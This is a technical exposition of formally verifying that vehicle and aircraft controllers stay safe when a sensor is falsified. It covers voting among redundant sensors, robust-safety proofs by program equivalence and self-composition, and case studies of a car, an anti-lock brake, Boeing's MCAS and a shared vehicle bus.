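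This guard is unsafe for any offset above zero, however small. It requires only the minimum safe distance, so any understatement of the speed creates a range of distances at which the car wrongly accelerates. For the car with `A = B = ε = 1` at 10 m/s and an offset of 0.1 m/s, this range runs from 69.8 m to 71 m, and a car that starts 70 m away hits the obstacle at 1.4 m/s.

An unbounded attack makes the impact worse. If the speed sensor reports 0 m/s throughout, the guard requires only 1 m of clearance for the car with `A = B = ε = 1`. The car, which started 60 m from the obstacle, may then accelerate in every cycle until it hits the obstacle at 14.8 m/s.

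Overstating the speed makes the car brake earlier than necessary. For example, a reading of 11 m/s makes the guard require 83.5 m. Braking early doesn't violate the theorem's postcondition, which covers only the obstacle ahead. A car that stops unnecessarily on a highway can still be hit from behind, but the model would have to include the following car to show this.

### Why a single distance sensor cannot be enough

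No repair to the guard, such as requiring more distance, works against an unbounded attack on the only distance sensor unless the repaired guard never lets the car accelerate.

For any controller, suppose there is a speed and a distance reading `D` at which it accelerates for a full control period. Suppose also that the real obstacle is far enough away for the car to stop if it brakes at once, but too close for it to stop after another period of acceleration. With `A = B = ε = 1` and a speed of 10 m/s, any distance above 50 m and up to 71 m meets this condition. If the attacker makes the sensor report `D`, the controller receives the same numbers as it would on a clear road, so it may accelerate, and the car can then no longer stop in time.

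A controller that stores earlier readings could detect an obstacle's sudden jump from 60 m to 200 m, but an attacker can avoid the jump by making the sensor add the same 50 m to every reading from the moment the obstacle comes into range. The reported distance then shrinks at the right rate and is consistent with the speedometer. An obstacle that really was 50 m farther away would produce the same readings, so no check on the readings can distinguish the two situations.

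The argument fails if the controller has other information about the distance, such as a second sensor's reading or a limit on the first sensor's error. Voting between several sensors builds on the idea of adding a second one.

An attack on the speed sensor alone is easier to defend against. If the distance sensor is still accurate, a controller can estimate the speed from the change in distance between two readings. The guard above doesn't make this estimate, which is why the car crashes in the example, but a better-designed guard could.

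### What the modeller has to decide

The definitions leave several decisions to the modeller, starting with which readings belong in `S_A`. A lidar or radar may provide both the distance to the car ahead and its relative speed. Putting only the distance in `S_A` assumes that the attacker can falsify one output of the device but not the other. Many vehicles also combine several sensors into one estimate. Assigning an arbitrary value to that estimate gives the attacker control over the combined result. Assigning an arbitrary value to one input instead keeps the combining software in the model, so a proof can account for any protection the software offers.

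The number of sensors under attack matters too. `S_A` stays fixed for a whole run, so `{v_s1}` describes an attacker who may falsify the first speed sensor and can never touch the others. An attacker who falsifies one sensor now and another a moment later needs a choice inside the loop. For two speed sensors, this would be

`(v_s1 := *; v_s2 := v_p) ∪ (v_s1 := v_p; v_s2 := *)`

Xiang and colleagues use this form for the two angle-of-attack sensors in their simplified model of a Boeing 737 MAX control function. In each cycle, one sensor reports the true angle and the other reports an arbitrary value.

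The designer must also decide whether to bound the attack. A proof against an unbounded attack holds whatever the attacker does to the sensor, and the designer doesn't have to choose a number, but many useful controllers fail against such an attack. A safe design may be possible if the attack is bounded, but the theorem then depends on the bound `o`, which someone has to justify for the actual sensor and detector.

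Finally, the error may be constant or varying. Both definitions let it change in every cycle. To model a constant error, as from a badly calibrated sensor, one chooses it once before the loop starts:

`e := *; ?(-o ≤ e ∧ e ≤ o); (d_s := d_p + e; ...)*`

Whether the sensor error is constant or varying can make a large difference. Suppose a controller estimates speed from two distance readings taken 0.1 s apart. A constant error of 0.5 m cancels out, but if the error changes from +0.5 m to -0.5 m between the readings, the estimate is wrong by 10 m/s. A proof against varying errors also covers constant ones, so it is the better choice if a designer can obtain it.

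### Which attacks the definitions can express

The table sorts common attacks by how well the two definitions represent them. "Over-approximated" means the model allows everything the real attack can do and more.

| Attack | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any false value, new in each cycle | covered directly | this is the unbounded definition |
| False value within a fixed distance of the true one | covered directly | this is the bounded definition |
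| Constant error | over-approximated | the model also allows the error to change |
| Replay of recorded readings | over-approximated | the model also allows values never recorded |
| Slow drift | over-approximated | the model also allows sudden jumps |
| Attack during a limited time | over-approximated | the model also allows false values at all other times |
| Missing reading that triggers a fallback | needs another model | the controller must be able to detect the gap |
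| Delay that lengthens the control period | needs another model | the plant must allow more time than the guard assumes |
| False or hidden objects in a camera or lidar scene | needs another model | the car model contains one obstacle and one distance |

Signal injection is the clearest example of an attack that the model can cover directly. Xiang and colleagues describe an attack on anti-lock brakes in which a thin electromagnetic device near a wheel cancels the sensor's true signal and adds a false one. They model it by replacing the wheel-speed assignment with `:= *`. Any quantity the controller computes from the wheel speed is then also wrong, with no further changes to the model.

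A proof that succeeds against an over-approximated attack also covers the real attack, but when a proof fails, the crash may be one that the real attack cannot cause. Consider a replay attack on a car that has been braking since the start. All its recorded speeds are higher than its current one, so replaying them makes the guard stricter, but `v_s := *` also allows the dangerous reading of 9 m/s. Replaying distances can still cause a crash, because the car was farther from the obstacle earlier. If the car in the crash example had been braking for two seconds before it reached 60 m and 10 m/s, its distance reading from two seconds ago would be 82 m. The guard requires only 71 m, so the replay lets the car accelerate into the same crash.

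The bounded definition covers replay and drift only while the total error stays within `o`. The error from replayed distances may exceed any fixed `o`, because it equals the distance the car has covered since the recording. That distance grows with the car's speed, which the model does not limit.

The 2024 paper proposes a more precise model of attacks of limited duration as future work. The attacker would choose time windows, which could repeat, and a different offset for each, depending on the state of the system. Existing safety proofs cover such attacks as long as every offset stays within `o`. The more precise model would help when the present one allows a crash that requires false readings at times when the attacker cannot send them. Lanotte and colleagues had earlier modelled when attacks begin and how long they last, using a notation for interacting processes. Their model represents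 physics in discrete steps, whereas hybrid programs use differential equations.

Xiang and colleagues assume that a sensor attack doesn't change how often the controller runs, but a single delayed message can break this assumption if the controller waits for it. The car then keeps its last acceleration for longer than `ε`. If the controller instead reuses the previous sensor value, the unbounded definition covers the attack, because the reused value is a false value like any other.

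If an attacker delays the controller's decisions, a car can crash even though every reading is true. Suppose the car with `A = B = ε = 1` is travelling at 10 m/s, 72 m from the obstacle. The guard requires 71 m, so the car accelerates. An attacker now delays the next decision by one second. After two seconds of acceleration, the car is travelling at 12 m/s and has 50 m left, but it needs 72 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 6.6 m/s. A model of this attack has to allow two seconds in the plant's domain while the guard still uses one. Neither definition does this, because both leave the plant unchanged. A designer who expects such delays can put the longer period into the guard, which then requires 94 m at 10 m/s.

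If the software reacts to a missing reading, the model needs a new variable. The modeller can add a flag for whether a reading arrived, let the attacker set it in each cycle, and add a branch in which the controller brakes whenever the reading is missing. An attack on the commands sent to the engine or brakes is easier to add because it needs the same kind of edit to `a`. Xiang and colleagues note that their approach extends to such attacks, and *HyTwin* uses dL to model sensor attacks, actuator attacks and countermeasures in industrial control systems.

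Attacks on cameras and lidars are harder to represent. These sensors produce images or point clouds, and software then computes a list of objects from them. The car model starts after that step, with a single distance `d_s`. If the attack only makes the nearest obstacle appear too near or too far, `d_s := *` covers the result. The model has no variables for a nonexistent pedestrian, a truck mistaken for two cars, or a cyclist placed in the wrong lane. Representing these would require a model with several objects, each with a position and a type, and a controller that can steer around them. The extended logic from the highway proof is a plausible starting point because it can handle a changing number of cars, but that proof assumes accurate readings.

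## Proving that one compromised sensor cannot make a safe system unsafe

A car with a single speed sensor can crash after one false reading. An obvious remedy is to install three speed sensors and have the controller use a value that at least two of them report. Xiang and colleagues show how to prove that this works. Their method needs neither a loop invariant nor a solution of the differential equations, because it only compares the car under attack with the same car without the attack. It does not prove that the car is safe without the attack.

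### What robust safety promises

Let `P` be a hybrid program and `S_A` the set of readings an attacker controls. `P` is robustly safe under this attack if

`safe(P) → safe(attacked(P, S_A))`

Here `safe(P)` means that the safety formula for `P` holds, and `attacked(P, S_A)` is `P` with the unbounded attack added. So if the system is safe without the attack, it is also safe with it.

The definition requires safety under attack only if the system is safe without an attack, so an unsafe system counts as robustly safe. The slides for the conference talk by Xiang and colleagues include this warning as "Robustness of Safety ≠ Safety". Suppose someone deletes the guard from the one-obstacle car, so that the car may accelerate at any time. It can now hit the obstacle even when no sensor is compromised. `safe(P)` is therefore false, which makes the implication true, and the car counts as robustly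 safe under every attack.

To show that a car is safe under attack, a designer needs two results: robust safety, and ordinary safety with uncompromised sensors. Ordinary safety has been proved for the one-obstacle car. Many other systems have no such proof, because their physics is too complicated or nobody can write down their correct behaviour as a formula, so engineers rely on tests instead. They may still be able to prove robust safety for such a system, but the conclusion that it is safe under attack is then only as reliable as the tests.

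The car with one speed sensor is not robustly safe, because it is safe with honest sensors and can crash after one false reading.

### Matching every attacked run with an honest one

Proving robust safety directly would mean reasoning about two safety claims at once, so Xiang and colleagues compare program runs instead. For a set `H` of variables, two programs `α*` and `β*` are H-equivalent, written `α* ≈_H β*`, if for every run of either program, the other has a run with the same number of cycles in which the variables in `H` have the same values as in the first run, both at the start and after every cycle.

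The definition applies in both directions, but for a sensor attack one direction holds automatically, because an attacked sensor may also report the true value. The proof only needs to find a corresponding honest run for every attacked run.

This is impossible for the car with one speed sensor. In the crash example with `A = B = ε = 1`, the false reading lets the car speed up from 10 to 11 m/s in the first cycle. The honest car may only brake from that starting state, so its speed after one cycle is at most 10 m/s, and no honest run has the same `v_p`.

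H-equivalence implies robust safety if `H` contains all the variables in the precondition and the postcondition, which for the car are `v_p`, `d_p`, `A` and `B`. Suppose that the two programs are equivalent on this set, and that some attacked run starts in a state satisfying the precondition and ends in a collision. The matching honest run starts and ends with the same values of these variables, so it also satisfies the precondition and ends in a collision. This is impossible if the original system is safe, so no such attacked run exists in that case.

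The converse fails, as a tiny program from the same paper illustrates:

`(b := 1; a := b)*`

The attacker controls `a`, the precondition is `a > 0 ∧ b > 0`, and the postcondition is `b > 0`. The program is safe with and without the attack because nothing makes `b` negative. But `a` can be 7 after a cycle under attack, while in the original it can only be 1, so the programs are not equivalent on `{a, b}`. The published example has only `a > 0` as its precondition, so a run that starts with `b = -1` and executes no cycles violates the postcondition. The original is therefore unsafe, and robust safety holds vacuously, as it does for the car without a guard.

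A failed equivalence proof is therefore no evidence of danger, because the attack may change something irrelevant to safety or shift the system's behavior in a harmless direction.

### The five rules on a car with three speed sensors

The improved car has this controller:

```
voting ≡ v_s1 := v_p; v_s2 := v_p; v_s3 := v_p;
         (  (?v_s1 = v_s2; v_s := v_s1)
          ∪ (?v_s1 = v_s3; v_s := v_s1)
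          ∪ (?v_s2 = v_s3; v_s := v_s2) )
ctrl   ≡ voting; d_s := d_p; (accel ∪ brake); t := 0
```

The physics and the guard stay the same. If an attacker controls `v_s1`, the other two sensors still agree, so the vote sets `v_s` to the true speed. In the crash example, the readings are now 9, 10 and 10 m/s, so the vote returns 10 and the car brakes in time.

To turn this observation into a theorem about the whole car, Xiang and colleagues prove five rules for H-equivalence. In the table, a program "reads" a variable if it may use the value the variable had before the program started.

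| Rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Identity | Every program is equivalent to itself, on any `H`. |
| Shrinking | Programs that are equivalent on a set are equivalent on every subset. |
| Extension | Programs that are equivalent on `H` stay equivalent if one adds variables that neither program mentions. |
| Sequence | If `α ≈_H β` and `γ ≈_H δ`, then `α; γ ≈_H β; δ`, provided `H` contains every variable that `γ` or `δ` reads. |
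| Loop | If `α ≈_H β`, then `α* ≈_H β*`, provided `H` contains every variable that `α` or `β` reads. |

The proof splits each control cycle into the vote and `rest`, which is everything after the vote, including the guard, the choice of acceleration and the differential equations.

| Step | The two programs | Equivalent on | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `voting` and attacked `voting` | `v_s`, `v_p` | both always end with `v_s = v_p` |
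| 2 | `voting` and attacked `voting` | `v_s`, `v_p`, `d_p`, `A`, `B`, `ε` | extension |
| 3 | `rest` and `rest` | the same six | identity |
| 4 | `voting; rest` and attacked `voting; rest` | the same six | sequence |
| 5 | the two complete loops | the same six | loop |
| 6 | the two complete loops | `v_p`, `d_p`, `A`, `B` | shrinking |

Step 6 gives equivalence on the variables of the precondition and postcondition, which implies robust safety. Only the first step requires reasoning about the vote. The differential equations appear in step 3, where the proof compares them with themselves without analyzing them.

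The condition in the sequence rule prevents a false proof. For the unprotected car, the normal assignment `v_s := v_p` and the attacked one, `v_s := *`, are equivalent on `{v_p, d_p, A, B, ε}` because neither changes any of these variables. If `rest` could be appended to both, the unprotected car would be proved robustly safe. But `rest` reads `v_s`, which is missing from the set, so the rule doesn't apply. Adding `v_s` to the set makes the two assignments inequivalent. In practice, to use the rule, the designer must find a point in the program where the attack no longer affects any variable that later code will use.

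The same steps work for an attack on `v_s2` or `v_s3`. They also work for an attacker who falsifies one sensor in this cycle and another in the next, although the published theorem fixes the attacked sensor for the whole run. Step 1 still holds because the vote uses only the current cycle's readings, and two sensors report the true value in every cycle.

Together with the safety proof for uncompromised sensors, this result shows that a car with three speed sensors never hits the obstacle, whatever one of those sensors reports, as long as the model's other assumptions hold. One of these assumptions is that the car's single distance sensor is not compromised.

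KeYmaera X did not check this proof or either of the proofs in the next studies, because it handles claims about one program and H-equivalence relates two. Xiang and colleagues wrote the decomposition proofs on paper and used KeYmaera X for another technique, self-composition, which combines both programs into one. In their slides, they announce work on a more expressive logic for such comparisons. The missing machine check is less serious here than it would be for the highway proof, because a reader can check the derivation above in a few minutes. It still matters, because one of the paper proofs contains an error that a prover would have rejected.

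### An anti-lock brake with a spoofed wheel sensor

An anti-lock brake compares the speed of a wheel with the speed of the vehicle. If the wheel slows down much faster than the vehicle can, it is about to lock and slide, so the controller reduces the brake pressure until the wheel turns freely again. The model by Xiang and colleagues has one wheel, with speed `ω` and radius `R`, and measures the difference as the slip ratio:

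`λ = (v - ωR) / v`

A freely rolling wheel has slip 0 and a locked wheel has slip 1. The controller calculates the slip from the sensed speeds, compares it with a reference value, and applies either no braking torque or the maximum. The physics uses the true slip to calculate how well the tyre grips the road, with a formula that contains an exponential. The postcondition is that if `v_p > 25`, then `ω_p ≥ 1`, which means the wheel does not lock while the vehicle is moving fast.

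If the electromagnetic device near the wheel falsifies `ω_s`, a wheel on the point of locking may appear to roll freely, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that the system is not robustly safe. They then add two more wheel-speed sensors and a majority vote:

`if (ω_s1 = ω_s2 ∨ ω_s1 = ω_s3) then ω_s := ω_s1 else ω_s := ω_s2`

where `∨` means "or". If at most one sensor is false, the result is always the true wheel speed. The proof then follows the same steps as for the car and ends with equivalence on `ω_p` and `v_p`. It restores robust safety for any one compromised wheel-speed sensor. The exponential in the tyre formula would make an ordinary safety proof difficult, but here it sits in the part that the proof compares with itself.

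Nobody has proved that this brake is safe when no sensor is compromised, and as printed it is not. The precondition requires `v_p = 100` and `ω_p ≥ 0`, so it allows a vehicle to start at full speed with a locked wheel, which violates the postcondition before the controller first runs. The printed controller also applies full torque when the slip is above the reference value and releases the brake when it is below, the reverse of what an anti-lock brake does. Robust safety only requires a system that is safe without an attack to stay safe under one, so the unprotected brake, taken literally, is robustly safe too.

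These look like slips in writing down the model, and they don't affect the equivalence proof for the vote. Equivalence on `ω_p` and `v_p` carries over any precondition and postcondition about these two variables, and it would also hold for a corrected controller. But the study shows how little robust safety requires of the system it protects, since the proof about the vote is correct even though the modeled brake works backwards.

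### What happens when honest sensors disagree slightly

Both votes test whether two readings are exactly equal. This causes no problem in the models because every uncompromised sensor reports the exact true value. Real sensors have noise, so two uncompromised readings of the same wheel will almost never be identical.

The car's vote has three tests and no branch for when all of them fail. If the readings are 20.00, 20.01 and a spoofed 9 m/s, no two match, so every test fails and the run ends. A safety proof for a noisy version of this model would therefore cover almost no runs, the same problem that misplaced tests cause.

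The anti-lock brake's vote always returns a value, because it falls back on sensor 2. That makes it worse in one case. Suppose the honest sensors measure 100.0 and 100.1 and the attacker makes the remaining one report 40:

| Spoofed sensor | Readings of sensors 1, 2, 3 | The vote returns | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 100.0, 100.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 100.0, 40, 100.1 | 40 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 100.0, 100.1, 40 | 100.1 | 100.0 |

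When no two readings match exactly, the vote always returns sensor 2's reading, so an attacker who controls sensor 2 controls the result. A real anti-lock brake that received 40 would treat the wheel as nearly locked and release the brake. The theorem about the vote is still true, but its assumption that honest sensors give identical readings fails on any real wheel.

Taking the median, the middle one of the three readings, solves the problem. The two honest readings are `h₁` and `h₂`, with `h₁ ≤ h₂`. If the spoofed reading is below `h₁`, the median is `h₁`. If it is above `h₂`, the median is `h₂`. If it is between them, the median is the spoofed reading. The attacker can therefore move the median only between the two honest readings, here 100.0 and 100.1.

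The decomposition proof also survives noise if the vote takes the median. Suppose each of the car's honest speed sensors may be wrong by up to `r`:

`e1 := *; ?(-r ≤ e1 ∧ e1 ≤ r); v_s1 := v_p + e1`

and likewise for the other two. Without an attack, the median can be any value from `v_p - r` to `v_p + r`. With one sensor under attack, it lies between two honest readings, so it can be any value in the same range and nothing outside it. The honest and the attacked vote can produce exactly the same results, which is all that step 1 of the proof needs. One spoofed sensor can then do nothing that ordinary sensor noise could not already have done.

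The way the modeller writes the noise can limit the attacker, because an attack replaces assignments to `v_s1` but leaves tests unchanged. If the noise were an arbitrary assignment to `v_s1` followed by a test that keeps it close to `v_p`, the test would remain under attack, and the attacker could only choose values within the noise bound.

The noise also makes the other half of the argument harder. The car now has to be safe even when its speed readings are wrong by up to `r`. The guard from the honest-sensor proof does not ensure this, because it leaves no margin for a reading below the true speed. The guard needs the kind of safety margin that designers use against bounded attacks.

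For the one-obstacle car, even two speed sensors are enough to prevent a crash if the controller uses the larger reading. If an honest sensor reports the exact speed, then with one sensor spoofed, `v_s` is still at least `v_p`, and a higher reading only makes the guard stricter. Whenever the attacked car may accelerate, the honest car may too, and both may always brake. Every possible motion of the attacked car is therefore also possible for the honest one, so robust safety follows. The six-step proof would fail at its first line because `v_s` is no longer the same in both programs. The decomposition works well where the attack's effect disappears early in the cycle, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, but it does not cover designs like this one.

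A third sensor lets the car keep driving normally when one sensor is compromised. Suppose the car with `A` = 2, `B` = 6 and `ε` = 0.1 is travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 200 m ahead. If one of its two sensors reports 60 m/s, the guard requires 308 m and the car brakes, although 36 m would have been enough. An attacker could use this to stop the car in the middle of a highway. Taking the median of three readings prevents this. The postcondition `d_p > 0` doesn't distinguish the two designs, so a designer who wants to avoid unnecessary stops has to check what values `v_s` can take, or add a postcondition about such stops.

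Voting does not help if the attacker compromises two of the three sensors. Three identical wheel sensors mounted side by side might all respond to the same electromagnetic device, and the theorem would then not cover the attack. For the car, Xiang and colleagues suggest measuring the speed "by different mechanisms". They also mention attack-resilient state estimation, in which Pajic and colleagues solve an optimization problem over many readings with bounded noise to search for the sensors that are probably malicious.

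### Two angle-of-attack sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX

Separating the two halves ought to help most in the aircraft study. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX pushes the nose down in manual flight when the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing, becomes high. Boeing added it because the aircraft's new engines tended to pitch the nose up, which risks a stall. The aircraft has two sensors for this angle, but on many 737 MAX aircraft MCAS used only one. In two fatal crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reported a high angle and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nobody had spoofed the sensors, but the model represents faults and attacks the same way.

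A safety proof for the whole aircraft is beyond present methods, according to Xiang and colleagues. Their model therefore gives only names to the flight dynamics, the MCAS commands, the precondition and the postcondition. It spells out nothing except how the angle reaches MCAS:

```
ctrl_aoa ≡ (  (s_L := aoa_p; s_R := *)
            ∪ (s_L := *; s_R := aoa_p) );
           (aoa_s := s_L ∪ aoa_s := s_R)
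```

`aoa_p` is the true angle, `s_L` and `s_R` are the left and right readings, and `aoa_s` is the value that MCAS receives. Xiang and colleagues conclude that this system is not robustly safe if either sensor is compromised, because `aoa_s` can be false. They then model Boeing's proposed fix, a comparison of the two sensors, by adding at the end

`(?s_L = s_R) ∪ (?¬(s_L = s_R); aoa_s := 0)`

where `¬` means "not". If the readings agree, MCAS uses them. If they disagree, it receives 0, a low angle at which it has no reason to act. Xiang and colleagues state that the fixed system is robustly safe against an attack on either sensor, and prove it with the same five rules. The proof begins with the claim that the fixed `ctrl_aoa` and its attacked version are equivalent on `aoa_s` and `aoa_p`.

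Under the definition of an attack, however, the proof fails at its first step, because the fixed program is not equivalent to its attacked version. The model already lets one sensor report anything in every cycle, before any attack. An attack on the left sensor replaces both assignments to `s_L` with arbitrary ones, so the first branch becomes `s_L := *; s_R := *` and both sensors can be false in the same cycle. If the true angle is 5 degrees and both report 20, the comparison passes and MCAS receives 20. Without the attack, the fixed program can only produce the true angle or 0.

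The verdict on the original design also changes. Its model can send MCAS any angle even without an attack, so the attacked and unattacked programs are equivalent. By the definition, the design that crashed is therefore robustly safe, though again only because of the "if" in that definition.

The outcome depends on what one assumes about the sensors before and during the attack:

| Design | Before the attack | During the attack | MCAS can receive before | MCAS can receive during | Equivalent |
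|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | one sensor false | left sensor attacked, possibly both false | any angle | any angle | yes |
| Fixed | one sensor false | left sensor attacked, possibly both false | true angle or 0 | any angle | no |
| Fixed | one sensor false | only the left sensor false | true angle or 0 | true angle or 0 | yes |
| Original | both sensors true | only the left sensor false | true angle | any angle | no |
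| Fixed | both sensors true | only the left sensor false | true angle | true angle or 0 | no |

Xiang and colleagues need the claim in the third row, and probably intended it. It requires the attacked sensor to be the only faulty one. Under that assumption, the rest of their proof works, and comparing the sensor readings keeps a single false angle from reaching MCAS.

The last row is closer to the practical question of whether an attack on one sensor can harm a real aircraft whose sensors otherwise work. Equivalence fails here because the value 0 appears only under attack. An attacker who controls one sensor can switch MCAS off at any moment by making the readings disagree, including at a high angle of attack, where Boeing wanted it to act. The model leaves out the flight dynamics, which determine whether the aircraft then remains safe. The third row's proof assumes that it does, because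 "safe without the attack" there means safe with a sensor that may fail at any time, and so with MCAS receiving 0 at any time. Flight tests and simulators have to check that assumption.

With only two sensors, the designers had little choice but to make MCAS stop using both readings when they disagree, because one is wrong and there is no way to tell which. With a third independent reading, MCAS could use the median and keep working.

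The software that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020 also compares the two sensors, but with a tolerance. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted, MCAS does not activate. The exact test in the model would keep MCAS off almost permanently, since two uncompromised sensors rarely give exactly the same reading. However, the tolerance lets an attacker falsify one sensor's reading while keeping it within 5.5 degrees of the other's. This is a bounded attack, which the proof does not cover. Boeing also limited MCAS to one activation each time the angle becomes high, and limited the strength of its command so that pilots can counter it by pulling back on the control column. These two limits still apply if both sensors report the same false angle, which the comparison cannot detect. A proof that included them would have to replace the abstract MCAS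 with its actual commands and model at least part of how the aircraft responds.

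## Proving that an untrusted sensor cannot reach the controls

A speed sensor or an angle-of-attack sensor has to influence how the vehicle moves, so a designer can only limit the harm from a false reading. A cabin thermometer should not influence speed or steering. Its false readings are dangerous only if the software lets them reach the driving controls, for example through a shared variable or network.

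Xiang and colleagues call the property that rules out a path from an untrusted sensor to the controls robustness of high-integrity state. The designer chooses a set `H` of high-integrity variables, such as the speed, and a set `S_A` of untrusted readings. The property holds if the program and its attacked version are H-equivalent, so that every attacked run has a counterpart without the attack in which the variables in `H` have the same values after every control cycle.

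Computer security has a closely related property called noninterference. A program satisfies it if confidential inputs, such as a password, do not influence the outputs that outsiders can observe. The same idea applies to trust, where untrusted inputs must not influence trusted outputs.

Unlike robust safety, this property involves no precondition or postcondition, so an unsafe system does not pass automatically. A car without a guard could hit the obstacle, but it may still be true that the thermometer cannot affect its speed.

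### Two copies in one program

Xiang and colleagues add cabin heating to the one-obstacle car:

```
heat ≡ temp_s := temp_p;
       (  (?temp_s > T; thermo := -1)
        ∪ (?temp_s < T; thermo := 1)
        ∪ (?temp_s = T) )
ctrl ≡ heat; v_s := v_p; d_s := d_p; (accel ∪ brake); t := 0
```

`T` is the target temperature, and the plant gets the extra equation `temp_p' = thermo`. The decomposition rules that worked for the voting car do not help here. A false temperature reading gives the heater the wrong command, which makes the cabin itself too hot or too cold. The sequence rule would need `thermo` and `temp_p` in `H`, but the attack changes both.

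Self-composition, which combines the two programs into one, avoids this problem. The technique comes from research on information flow in ordinary software. For hybrid programs, Xiang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Make the trusted choices explicit. The controller's choice `accel ∪ brake` becomes `c := *` at the start of the cycle and `if c then accel else brake` later on. The car can still do exactly what it could before.
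2. Copy the program and rename every variable that it writes, here by adding a 2. The copies share only constants such as `A`, `B` and `ε`.
3. Attack the second copy by replacing its temperature reading with `temp_s2 := *`, and give it the first copy's choice with `c2 := c`.
4. Run the first controller, then the second, and then both physical motions together in one system of differential equations.

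The result, with `ctrl` and `ctrl2` in their rewritten forms, is

```
motion ≡ d_p' = -v_p,   v_p' = a,   temp_p' = thermo,   t' = 1,
         d_p2' = -v_p2, v_p2' = a2, temp_p2' = thermo2, t2' = 1
         & v_p ≥ 0 ∧ v_p2 ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε ∧ t2 ≤ ε
both   ≡ (c := *; ctrl; c2 := c; ctrl2; motion)*
```

and the claim to prove is

`v_p = v_p2 ∧ d_p = d_p2 → [both] (v_p = v_p2 ∧ d_p = d_p2)`

This is an ordinary dL formula, and the equality of the two cars' speeds and distances serves as its own loop invariant. At the start of a cycle the cars have the same speed and distance, so their sensor readings match and their guards have the same truth value. The cars also make the same choice, so `a = a2`. During the motion, the difference between the speeds changes at the rate `a - a2`, which is zero, so the speeds stay equal and the distances do too. The proof never uses the formula inside the guard, so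 it would also work for a guard that is too weak. The temperatures do not appear in the invariant, so the proof holds however hot the attacker makes the second cabin.

The invariant should include the distance even if the designer cares only about speed, because if the distances differed, one guard might allow acceleration while the other did not.

Xiang and colleagues proved this formula in KeYmaera X. On paper, they also proved the general theorem that such a formula implies H-equivalence.

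### Why both cars must make the same choices

If each copy chose freely between accelerating and braking, the proof would fail for a reason unrelated to the thermometer. With `A` = 2, `B` = 6 and `ε` = 0.1, two cars that start at 20 m/s could have speeds of 20.2 and 19.4 m/s after one cycle. The duration of the motion, up to `ε`, is also a free choice, and it causes the same problem. If both cars accelerate, but one for 0.1 s and the other for 0.05 s, their speeds are 20.2 and 20.1 m/s. Putting both motions into one system of equations gives them the same duration.

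H-equivalence only requires that some matching honest run exists. Self-composition checks one candidate, the honest run with the same choices and durations. If it matches, the proof succeeds, but if it doesn't, another honest run might still match.

Sharing the choice also means assuming that whoever decides between accelerating and braking does so without regard to the cabin temperature. Xiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for a human driver, whose decisions should be the same in both runs. They acknowledge that a driverless car would need a more precise model, in which the driving software computes its decision instead of choosing arbitrarily, yet they describe the car in this example as autonomous. The theorem therefore shows that the heating code does not disturb a driving decision someone has already made, but not that a driving program with access to the temperature ignores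 it.

### When brake commands and heater commands share a bus

In the cabin-temperature car, the heating code and the driving code never write to the same variable, so the result is clear from reading the program. Real vehicles have many electronic control units that often exchange messages over an internal bus. Xiang and colleagues model such a bus with two variables. `busV` is the value on the bus, and the header `busH` is 0 for an acceleration command and 1 for a heater command. The bus carries one message per control cycle.

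First, the driving controller writes its command, `A` or `-B`, to `busV`. The next two steps are

```
send    ≡ (?busV = a; heat; busH := 1) ∪ busH := 0
receive ≡ (?busH = 0; a := busV) ∪ (?busH = 1; thermo := busV)
```

where `heat` now writes its result to `busV` instead of `thermo`. The heater may therefore use the bus only if the new acceleration command equals the current acceleration `a`. The published model calls this giving acceleration messages priority.

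For a car that is currently accelerating at 2 m/s², the possible cases are:

| New driving command | Message on the bus | Acceleration afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | heater command | 2, because `a` keeps its old value |
| 2 | acceleration command | 2, because the message repeats the old value |
| -6 | acceleration command | -6 |

In every row, the acceleration ends up equal to the new driving command. Even if the two copies put different messages on their buses in the same cycle, their driving commands agree because they have the same speed, distance and choice, so `a` and `a2` agree too. The proof then continues as before. Xiang and colleagues added `a = a2` to the equivalence formula and proved this version in KeYmaera X as well.

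The bus example shows what the proof adds to a simple analysis of which variables may depend on which. Such an analysis would flag the program, because `heat` writes to `busV` and the program copies `busV` into `a`. Ruling out the danger requires showing that the header prevents both from happening in the same cycle.

The priority rule matters as much as the header. If the heater could take over the bus whenever the reported temperature differed from the target, a false temperature could block a brake command. In the honest-sensor run that started 40 m from the obstacle, the car had to brake after 0.2 s, when it was moving at 20.4 m/s with 35.96 m left. Blocking that one command would let the car accelerate for another 0.1 s. It would then need 35.4 m to stop but have only 33.9 m, so it would hit the obstacle at about 4.2 m/s.

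The printed model does let the acceleration command reach the heater. When the cabin is exactly at its target temperature, `heat` leaves `busV` unchanged, but the header still becomes 1. The heater then treats the acceleration command left in `busV` as a heating command, so a car braking at 6 m/s² cools its cabin at 6 degrees per second. This looks like a mistake, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which shows only that the thermometer cannot influence the driving.

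### Missing cases and lost messages

The combined program continues only if both copies can continue. This leaves a gap in the proof if a test on an untrusted value has no alternative branch. Suppose the controller contained `?temp_s < 50` and nothing for higher temperatures. In a cabin at 60 degrees, the honest run would end at the test, while an attacked run with a false reading of 20 degrees would continue. The combined program would also end at the test, so the proof would not cover what the attacked car did next.

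Xiang and colleagues therefore require that an untrusted value never determines whether a run can continue. They propose an automatic check that finds every variable that might depend on the untrusted sensor, then verifies that none of them appears in the domain of a differential equation and that the tests on them cover all cases. The thermostat's tests pass because every number is above, below or equal to `T`. On the bus car, a simple version of this check would probably raise a false alarm, because it would treat `a`, and then `v_p`, as dependent on the thermometer, and `v_p` appears in the domain. Someone would have to justify that model with a more careful argument.

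Equal timing is a more serious restriction in practice. The proof compares cars whose controllers run equally often, and it assumes that the bus delivers one message per cycle. An attacker can break both assumptions by flooding the bus or delaying messages. A late brake command then has the same effect as the blocked one above, even though no sensor reading has reached `a`.

The modelled attack also changes only the thermometer's reading. An attacker who takes over the heating unit could put `A` on the bus with header 0, and the receiver would treat it as a genuine acceleration command. To include this attack, a modeller would have to let the attacker write to `busV` and `busH`. The proof would then fail unless the receiver could recognise the sender.

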